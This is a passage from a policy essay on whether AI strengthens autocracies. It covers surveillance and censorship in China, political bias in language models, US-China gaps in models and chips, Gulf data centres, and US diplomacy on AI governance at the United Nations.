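This does not prove that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who faces protests may buy cameras, buy weapons and harass the opposition as parts of one plan, and might have damaged the elections just as badly without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues favour this explanation. They also found a decline, measured less precisely, in countries that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest, which makes it harder to blame Chinese technology in particular. There were also only twenty-one heavy buyers, so different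 outcomes in a few of them would have closed much of the gap.

### Language models as censors

Facial recognition can help police find a person in a crowd. Language models can read what people write and answer their questions, which makes them useful for censorship as well as surveillance. The broadest recent survey of how China uses them is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government. It found that AI now performs much of China's online censorship, scanning huge amounts of material and deleting banned posts within seconds. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own platforms, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell these tools to smaller companies, which can then comply more cheaply.

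The same survey describes state-backed work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, intended to monitor what minorities say. Commercial models were not good enough in these languages, and the market was too small to justify improving them. Beijing is also pressing Chinese courts to let AI recommend judgments and sentences. But Ryan and colleagues read more than a hundred job advertisements for censors and concluded that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, though they expect this need to shrink.

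Censorship also reaches private conversations. In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a WeChat user who sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message disappeared from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it. Law, a democracy activist from Hong Kong, notes that video of the two leaders' conversation still spread widely outside China.

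Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) discusses a leaked dataset, which is less certain evidence. Some analysts think the dataset shows that language models are replacing human censors, but nobody has established where it came from. Contracts, job advertisements and leaks can show what a government is trying to do, but not how many protests it has prevented.

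Chinese chatbots are easier to study because researchers can question them directly. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment before release. By November 2025, 611 services had registered with the regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When questioned in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, while the other five refused no more than 2.8 per cent of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

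The gap was much smaller for less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Pan and Xu suspect that government rules play a role but caution that their comparison does not prove it. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a request at a time. They found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse help with a political activity in China than with the same activity in a foreign or fictional country. The models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

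This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often left criticism alone but removed posts that could bring people together. The government can learn about corrupt officials from criticism, but crowds can threaten it. The chatbots were less selective and refused some harmless criticism too. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies refuse too much because they fear punishment for refusing too little. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick into answering, but censorship does not have to be perfect, because most people may not bother to look for an answer that takes effort to find.

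### State media in the training data

Governments can also influence AI that they do not regulate. Language models learn from text on the internet, and states that control the press publish a great deal of it free of charge. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of Chinese web pages that developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, which suggests that other sites had spread the text further.

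To test whether such text affects a model's answers, the researchers further trained a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on scripted news. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. With more of this training, its description of China changed from an autocracy to a democracy. Commercial models showed a similar bias. When research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time.

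A test of 37 other countries found that models answering in a country's own language tended to be more favourable to its government if the country had less press freedom. The differences persisted in tests of newer models. State media may have even more influence in languages with little other text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

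Waight and colleagues think the effect has so far been unintended, though governments now have a reason to seek it. They did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion of a government. The effect may matter less inside China, where the authorities block ChatGPT and already require domestic models to follow political rules. It could help governments most by influencing readers abroad, including emigrants who use American models in their own language, but that would not protect a ruler from protesters at home.

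### What frightened citizens hide

Autocrats have always struggled to find out what is happening in their own countries, because citizens pretend to be loyal and officials report what their superiors want to hear. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could make this worse. If a government trains AI on censored data and uses it to make decisions, the results may confirm what its leaders already believe. The leaders then act on those results and punish people who object, which produces more misleading data. Democracies also use biased data, but a free press and elections give them more chances to notice it.

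Eddie Yang, a political scientist who also worked on the study of state media, tested part of this argument. Censorship software learns to recognize forbidden speech from examples, but people in a repressive country censor themselves or write in code, which leaves fewer examples. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem." He used a Chinese company's model for detecting political content to score ten million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo (Crooked Timber, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, 2023). Censorship AI became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, according to an abstract of the work quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023).

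A government could try to replace the data that repression removes with posts from freer countries. In the *Journal of Democracy* in 2023, Yang wrote that autocracies had the advantage in AI because they could collect valuable data from democracies. But according to Law, foreign data has not made up for the loss in simulations, partly because Chinese users write differently on Western platforms. Yang also argues that more computing power and data would not solve the problem.

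Law's claim that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read is too strong, given recent progress. Yang's early experiments used software that learned from examples of sensitive posts. Language models learn from a much wider range of text and can often work out a new pun or code word from its context, so they should need fewer such examples. But they still cannot learn from complaints that people were afraid to write. Better AI may therefore help the censor recognise disguised dissent without showing the ruler how many silent citizens share it.

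Language models may not give rulers more honest advice than officials do. Although a model has no career to protect, the people who build it do, and they may train it to avoid unwelcome answers. Leaders could use a private version without those restrictions, but it would still have been trained partly on state media and reports by frightened officials.

A ruler can be badly informed and still secure. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but he remained leader until his death in 1976. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical model of dictatorship, describes how rulers who rely on repression come to value loyalty over competence and so make more mistakes. AI could reinforce this tendency. For international law, the most worrying case may be AI that both protects a ruler from his own people and misleads him about his chances in a war.

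### False alarms and missed threats

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out another problem with surveillance. Even with good data, a system that searches for opponents will mostly flag innocent people, because real opponents are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are planning to overthrow the government, and that a system correctly classifies 99 per cent of both plotters and non-plotters. It will flag 99 plotters and 9,999 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people flagged will be a plotter. If the police raise the threshold for suspicion, they will flag fewer innocent people but miss more plotters.

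They conclude, correctly in principle, that better AI cannot remove this dilemma, but it can make the dilemma much less severe. If the system were right 99.99 per cent of the time, about half of the people it flagged would be plotters. Even the less accurate system would leave human officers about ten thousand people to investigate instead of a million. A government without independent courts may also be willing to harass many innocent people to catch a few opponents, although doing so can create the grievances it fears.

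China's health codes showed both the power and the drawbacks of such systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on a person's phone determined where they could go. In 2022, after a banking scandal in Henan Province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities demonstrated against the pandemic restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. The government lifted most restrictions in December and detained some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian see a failure of control, but the government stayed in power and ended the protests after changing one unpopular policy.

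In Iran, the authorities installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it. Surveillance did not prevent the uprising of January 2026, which spread to all 31 provinces. Even with AI, the government still depended on armed men, and it survived because they were willing to shoot. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI strengthens autocrats in some settings. It is good at identifying people the police already suspect and at sorting material for human reviewers. People who believe they are always being monitored by AI may also censor themselves, even when no surveillance is taking place. Their fear of it may fade if they see it make obvious mistakes.

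### Can surveillance make people less loyal?

Researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and elsewhere think digital control may cause some of the discontent it is supposed to suppress. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who know the state is watching them and censoring their posts may lose confidence in it. Deleting a post can also alert readers that something important has happened. Other research has found that people with less trust in public institutions are more likely to protest.

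Carrozza and colleagues add that protests in China recorded by the China Dissent Monitor have continued to rise. Unpaid wages and seized land give people reasons to protest with or without cameras. The researchers acknowledge that the rise does not show that surveillance has failed, because there might have been even more protests without it. Their argument about trust is plausible but incomplete, since they do not measure how much trust surveillance destroys. Some citizens may even trust a government more if they believe its cameras reduce crime.

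The rising count of protests is compatible with the earlier finding about facial recognition, because AI can make protests less likely to spread while a weaker economy gives people more to protest about. Most protests over wages or land also don't threaten the national government, which may learn useful information by letting some of them happen.

### Does AI help elected governments become illiberal?

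AI may help leaders who are still trying to escape the limits on their power more than it helps established autocrats, as Carrozza and colleagues argue. China built its system of control over decades, with a large network of officials and informers as well as computers, but the researchers say a government without such a network can now buy cameras, software and databases as a package. They mention the Philippines, Indonesia and Sri Lanka among the elected governments interested in these tools.

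The export data fit this view, because some weak democracies bought surveillance AI during unrest and their elections became less fair. But the data don't show how much of this decline came from the cameras and how much from the intentions of the leaders who bought them. Established democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI had no consistent decline in election quality. This suggests that courts, legislatures and the press can limit how governments use the technology, but a leader who has already weakened these institutions could use it more freely.

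There is also little evidence that AI caused the decline V-Dem recorded in the United States. That decline came mainly from Congress restraining the president less. American governments can still put political pressure on AI developers. According to Ryan and colleagues, a 2025 order by President Trump defined AI safety partly as freedom from "ideological bias", and the administration dropped earlier civil rights protections. That gives officials room to decide what counts as bias, but far less control than China's system of approving models before release.

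Courts can limit surveillance only where governments obey them. In 2019 Moscow's metro cameras helped police identify Nikolay Glukhin, who had protested alone. He won his case at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but Russia had left the court's jurisdiction in 2022. In a country that still accepted the court's authority, the same ruling could have forced a change in the law.

### What evidence would settle the question

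The most useful next step would be to repeat the Chinese weather study with data on police use of language models. Police forces adopt the models at different times, so researchers could compare areas with and without them after similar shocks, such as a bank failure. They would need data on the size and duration of protests as well as their number, preferably from sources that Chinese censors cannot reach. If AI makes the government more secure, protests should be smaller and spread less in areas with more AI.

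Public spending is another test. If AI can replace many censors and patrols, spending on internal security should fall relative to the size of the economy without an increase in unrest. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent about 1.33 trillion yuan on internal security in 2019, compared with an official military budget of 1.19 trillion, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the cost. Researchers could also rerun Yang's experiment with the language models of 2026. If repression no longer made them less accurate, his main objection to AI censorship would be much weaker.

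To find out what surveillance AI exports do, researchers need cases in which a government wanted the technology but could not get it. Some may already exist, because IBM, Microsoft and Google have restricted sales to certain governments or police forces. If elections decline as much in countries that lose a supplier and cannot find another as in countries that can still buy the technology, it is probably a result of authoritarian rule rather than a cause.

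None of this would show whether AI protects rulers from their own colleagues. Since 1945 insiders have removed more dictators than popular uprisings have, and none of these studies measures coups. AI could help a ruler watch his generals, but it could also give a security chief the means to replace him. A convincing answer would require evidence on whether autocracies that use a lot of AI last longer than others with similar wealth, armies and ruling parties. Few governments have used AI long enough for such a comparison.

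## Which states are gaining power from AI?

For AI to weaken international law by strengthening illiberal states, those states must gain power relative to democracies. A ruler who is secure at home does not automatically gain influence over other governments. In practice, the question mostly concerns China, because few other autocracies build much AI. A state can lead in one area and trail in another, so the best models, the chips to run them, their use across the economy and their use by armed forces should be compared separately.

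### The best models

American companies make the best AI models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, followed by models from Google and Anthropic. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

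In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It beat the leading American models at building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). How close China has really come depends on the method. The estimates below come from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, from Artificial Analysis (2026), and from a blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

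| Date | Chinese model | Method | Gap behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own tests | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, using Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, old index | 3 points out of 100 |
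| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis, new index | 12 points out of 100 |

The last two rows are for the same model in the same week. Artificial Analysis had replaced several of its tests, and 60 per cent of the new index depends on questions or answers that it keeps private. Companies can train their models for public tests, so the larger gap is probably the better guide, although the new tests also differ in subject and difficulty. The two estimates for July differ because Artificial Analysis gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and office work, where Kimi K3 is strong, while Epoch AI's index combines many tests and adjusts for their difficulty. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

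The figures in months show how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's, not how long China will need to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated that China would need about 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Percentages are even harder to interpret, because the last few points near the top of a test can take months of work. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3 per cent.

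Europe and the Gulf are further behind. Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147, and a Chinese model from January 2025 scored 139. The United Arab Emirates introduced a reasoning model called K2 Think in September 2025, but its developers built it on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

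### Compute and chip controls

The American lead is larger in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for Europe and everyone else. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, and some Chinese data centres may be secret. Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Caixin Global (2026), put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. China has the advantage in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States.

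American export controls are one reason for the gap in compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but not consistently. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide licensing rules, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that the controls had blocked.

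Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without importing any. The Commerce Department's BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop this, effective 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Operators already providing such compute have 90 days to get a licence.

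The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that work as one system count together, so a company can't avoid the rule by dividing its chips among several buildings.

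It is too early to see the effect in new models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how fast they run, and benchmark scores don't measure either. A government that can run a million copies of a slightly worse model may get more from AI than one that can run ten thousand copies of the best. But the controls can't take back models that Chinese companies have already trained, and they give China a strong reason to make its own chips.

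### Distillation and open-weight models

Chinese companies may also be close behind because they learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Zhang (2026), in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI*, notes that distillation is common in the industry and that OpenAI has released tools for it. However, OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of using it this way on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

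Sources disagree on how much of China's progress comes from training on American models' answers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted one American official who considered it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weakness at hacking as support for the accusations. American companies block most help with hacking in their public models, so a model trained on those models' answers would learn little about it. But Kimi K3 could also be weak at hacking because its developer put less effort into training that skill.

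The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) replies in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model again with Kimi K3.1 Pro after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is good evidence that distillation is not the whole explanation, although Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. 佘 also writes that Chinese companies launched no flagship model for more than two months before that release, and that some people took this as a sign that the defences were working. scaling01 lists other explanations for China's rapid progress: following is easier than leading, and companies train for well-known tests.

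A company that relies on copying will struggle to overtake the company it copies. So the more China's AI progress depends on distillation, the more secure the American lead is, and the more a crackdown on distillation would slow China down.

Chinese companies publish many of their best models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), and no government can now withdraw them. This weakens Amodei's plan to win countries over by offering them AI, because they can get a model almost as good without joining his coalition. Zhang thinks most developing countries want affordable tools more than membership in either bloc. But they still need hardware to run the models.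 Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs expensive servers, so a poor country that downloads it gains much less than a rich one.

### American data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have the money, energy and land that AI companies need most. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia are among the partners in its first gigawatt. That November the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi state company Humain. Each allowance is more than forty times the compute that the new rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese companies without a licence.

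These projects make two closed autocracies more powerful, but also more dependent on the United States. Chips become outdated within a few years, and the November 2026 rule restored licence requirements that cover both countries, so the United States can refuse to license replacements. American companies will also operate much of the equipment. This makes the companies dependent too, because one with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi has a reason not to offend its rulers, who could threaten to seize the site or cut off its power. The sites are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

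The Gulf monarchies are gaining power over their neighbours and over AI companies, though not obviously over the United States. They might use this power to win exceptions from shared rules, but they would struggle to challenge those rules without American approval.

### Use across the economy

A country may gain more power from using good AI models widely than from having the best one. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity and computers, change the balance of power only as they spread through the whole economy, which takes decades. In his account, the country with the most engineers able to adapt the technology to ordinary businesses gains most, even if another country has the best scientists. The more common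 view is that countries rise by dominating the most important new industries.

Ding tests this against three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook the other powers by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. It never did, which he attributes to the wider use of computers in the United States. He expected the United States to have the advantage in AI as well, because China has been much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them.

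The latest figures on AI use are mixed. Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 44 per cent in France, 28 per cent in the United States and 16 per cent in China. It based these estimates on data from its own products, so the figure for China, where most people use Chinese services, is less reliable. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. About a fifth of EU companies with at least ten employees used it in 2025, with national shares ranging from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania, according to the EU's statistics office.

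China is far ahead in factories. It installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, although many robots do fixed tasks that need little AI. In August 2025 its government set a target for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If Ding is right, competition that makes AI cheap could benefit China more than owning the best model would. Zhang also thinks the United States has struggled to create demand for AI outside its technology companies.

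AI may spread faster than Ding's history suggests. Factories had to be rebuilt for electricity, but a company can start using a language model in an afternoon, and AI can help adapt itself to the business. Reorganising a hospital or a ministry around AI will still take years. Ding's theory is also about long-term economic growth, but a sudden advantage in hacking or weapons could matter long before the economic gains appear.

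### Military and cyber use

The United States is ahead in hacking with AI. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI institutes tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best American models did so in about 20.

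The lead is shrinking, however. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent Chinese models matched American ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came second on Artificial Analysis's hacking index in October. The two government institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. American models would do worse if tested in their public versions, which refuse many such tasks.

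Open-weight models also give weaker states some of this power. One of them, Kimi K3, completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. A government with no AI industry could use the model against a badly defended company, though the simulation had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in.

Military AI is harder to measure precisely from outside the armed forces, and total military spending shows only what governments could afford. In 2024 the United States spent $997 billion on its military and China an estimated $314 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Germany, Britain and France together spent about $235 billion, and Saudi Arabia spent $80 billion, much of it on foreign weapons. The United States has also used AI to select targets in a major war, against Iran. China has not fought a major war since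 the technology appeared.

Having the best AI models matters less for some weapons, such as drones. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of their parts. Russia and Ukraine each produce more than a million drones a year, largely from Chinese components, though neither is a leader in AI research. In a war that depended on cheap drones, China's factories would be a bigger advantage than America's data centres.

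### Does regime type explain the differences?

Some writers think autocracy itself gives states an advantage. In *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, Qi argues, much as Danzig did, that having fewer scruples helps autocracies, but only if democracies neglect to respond. She focuses mainly on what governments are willing to do with AI, however, and says little about why some have so much more of it than others.

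Regime type is not decisive, since states with the same kind of government are in different positions. Among democracies, the United States is far ahead of France, Germany and Japan, which are all rich and well educated. In model quality, the United States is closer to China than to Europe's democracies. Some smaller democracies are powerful because they make something everyone needs, such as Taiwan's chips, the Dutch machines for making them and South Korea's memory chips.

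Autocracies differ just as much. China has dozens of competitive AI companies, while Russia, under sanctions and short of chips, has no model close to the leading ones. A large population is not enough either. India, which V-Dem has long classed as an electoral autocracy, has about as many people as China, but its economy is roughly a fifth of the size and it has no leading model. The Emirates and Belarus have similarly little political freedom, but the Emirates are important in AI because they have money, energy and American chips, and Belarus has none of these.

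Access to chips does not depend on regime type either. The November rule added licence requirements for both Brazil, a democracy, and Singapore, which V-Dem classes as an autocracy, because American officials feared that chips would reach China through them. An autocracy can therefore get chips more easily than a democracy if the United States trusts it more.

Regime type may still have indirect effects. An autocratic government can build power stations and data centres without local residents' consent, while Zhang notes that local resistance to such projects is growing in the United States. But American companies raise far more private capital, partly because investors expect courts to protect their property. These effects work in opposite directions, and with only two leading countries, nobody can separate them from the effects of size and wealth.

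The United States also complicates the argument because V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy. If limits on its presidency continued to weaken, a large share of the world's AI power would belong to an illiberal state because of American politics, not a transfer of technology. That would strengthen illiberal states more than anything China has achieved in AI so far.

### Could a small lead become decisive?

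Even a gap of a few months could grow if AI speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why this might happen. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI contributes little to research. But once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, total research effort would start growing at close to AI's rate, and the leader would reach that point first.

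The trend so far looks steadier. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Progress sped up that month, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. Progress can therefore speed up suddenly, but this jump came from a new method that Chinese companies copied within months.

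A straight line on this index can still mean very fast growth in what AI can do, because each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a test. In software, scaling01 reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country five months behind would have AI that can complete tasks about 42 per cent as long as the leader's. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, the leader's relative advantage stays constant under this kind of steady exponential growth. The relative gap widens only if the leader's growth rate exceeds the follower's.

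By scaling01's estimate, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year in July 2026, compared with about 14 for OpenAI, 14 for China's Moonshot and 16 for China's Z.ai. Without Mythos Preview, whose score he estimated, Anthropic's rate falls to 18, so much of its advantage depends on one model. He also suspects that American companies don't release their strongest models. If so, they could use those models for research, and public rankings would understate their lead.

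Other evidence suggests that followers can keep up. Open-weight models have stayed about four months behind in 2026, even as American models improved quickly. Kimi K3 also matched Anthropic's Fable 5 on a test of writing low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Such code speeds up experiments on new models. If Chinese companies have research tools almost as good as those of their American rivals, the Americans' tools alone won't widen their lead.

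Progress could still accelerate later, since the theory predicts little effect until AI can do most of the research itself. The number of chips a country has would then matter even more, because it would determine how many AI researchers the country could run. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to be fastest in fields such as mathematics and software, and slower where people have to wait for experiments. A country might therefore gain a large advantage in hacking within months but still need years to build new weapons in large numbers, which would give its rivals time to react.

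If a lead became decisive, an American company would probably gain it first, judging by the distribution of chips. A Chinese lead would be more likely if the United States relaxed its controls, if spies stole an American model, or if China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers.

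## Has AI made leading states and companies more unilateral?

The argument that AI weakens international law assumes that AI has made leading states and companies more unilateral, meaning more willing to act alone or outside shared rules when such rules are available. If AI is responsible, the change should have followed AI's rise and should be greater in AI policy than in trade or climate policy. The governments and companies should also cite AI as a reason.

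### The American position at the United Nations

The United States abruptly changed its position on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. That December, Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI, which the United Nations called a signature event of the American presidency of the Council. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, the British diplomat James Kariuki thanked the United States for its international leadership in governing AI.

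Nine months later, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that Washington "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Lexington Institute, an American think tank, welcomed his remarks in *Kratsios On AI*, interpreting them to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy. In August 2025, the United States had let the General Assembly create a scientific panel on AI without a vote. But in February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

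In a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump said his country would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day, Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes that meeting as the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

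Reports differ on a key word in Trump's speech to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead. The difference matters because opposing globalist regulation means refusing common rules, whereas someone who opposes robust regulation may object just as much to strict laws at home and have no particular quarrel with international law. "Globalist" matches his September speech, but his administration has also tried to stop American states from regulating AI. Wanting few AI rules anywhere and wanting to be free of the UN will lead a government to vote in much the same way there.

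Russia's position was closer to the American one than to that of France, which wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. 尚 and 谭 (2026) report in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* that Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Russia has no leading AI model, so a lead in AI cannot explain its view.

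### Cooperation on American terms

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, described a race for "global dominance" in AI. It said that too many international bodies had proposed burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan called for American diplomats to work within these bodies for rules that favoured innovation, not for the United States to leave them. The government would also help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies.

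The plan was tougher on export controls, urging allies to adopt American controls and not to sell China what American companies were barred from selling. If allies refused, the United States should consider using tariffs and its foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The government was openly prepared to use its own law to change what other countries' companies did.

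In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries meant to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

Pax Silica is a good example of what Weymouth calls a techno-bloc. Many governments take part, so it isn't unilateral in the ordinary sense, but they work outside universal institutions. Because the members signed a declaration rather than a treaty, the United States can change its policy without breaking a legal promise. As with its chip exports, Washington did not choose partners by regime type, since they include two autocracies, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

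The United States has made a limited agreement even with China, its main rival. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes the channel as a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

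None of this limits what either country may build. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Still, the incident channel is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a leader in AI no longer needs its rivals, because Trump accepted that he might need a warning from Beijing even though he rejects global governance.

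### China's proposals and its own conduct

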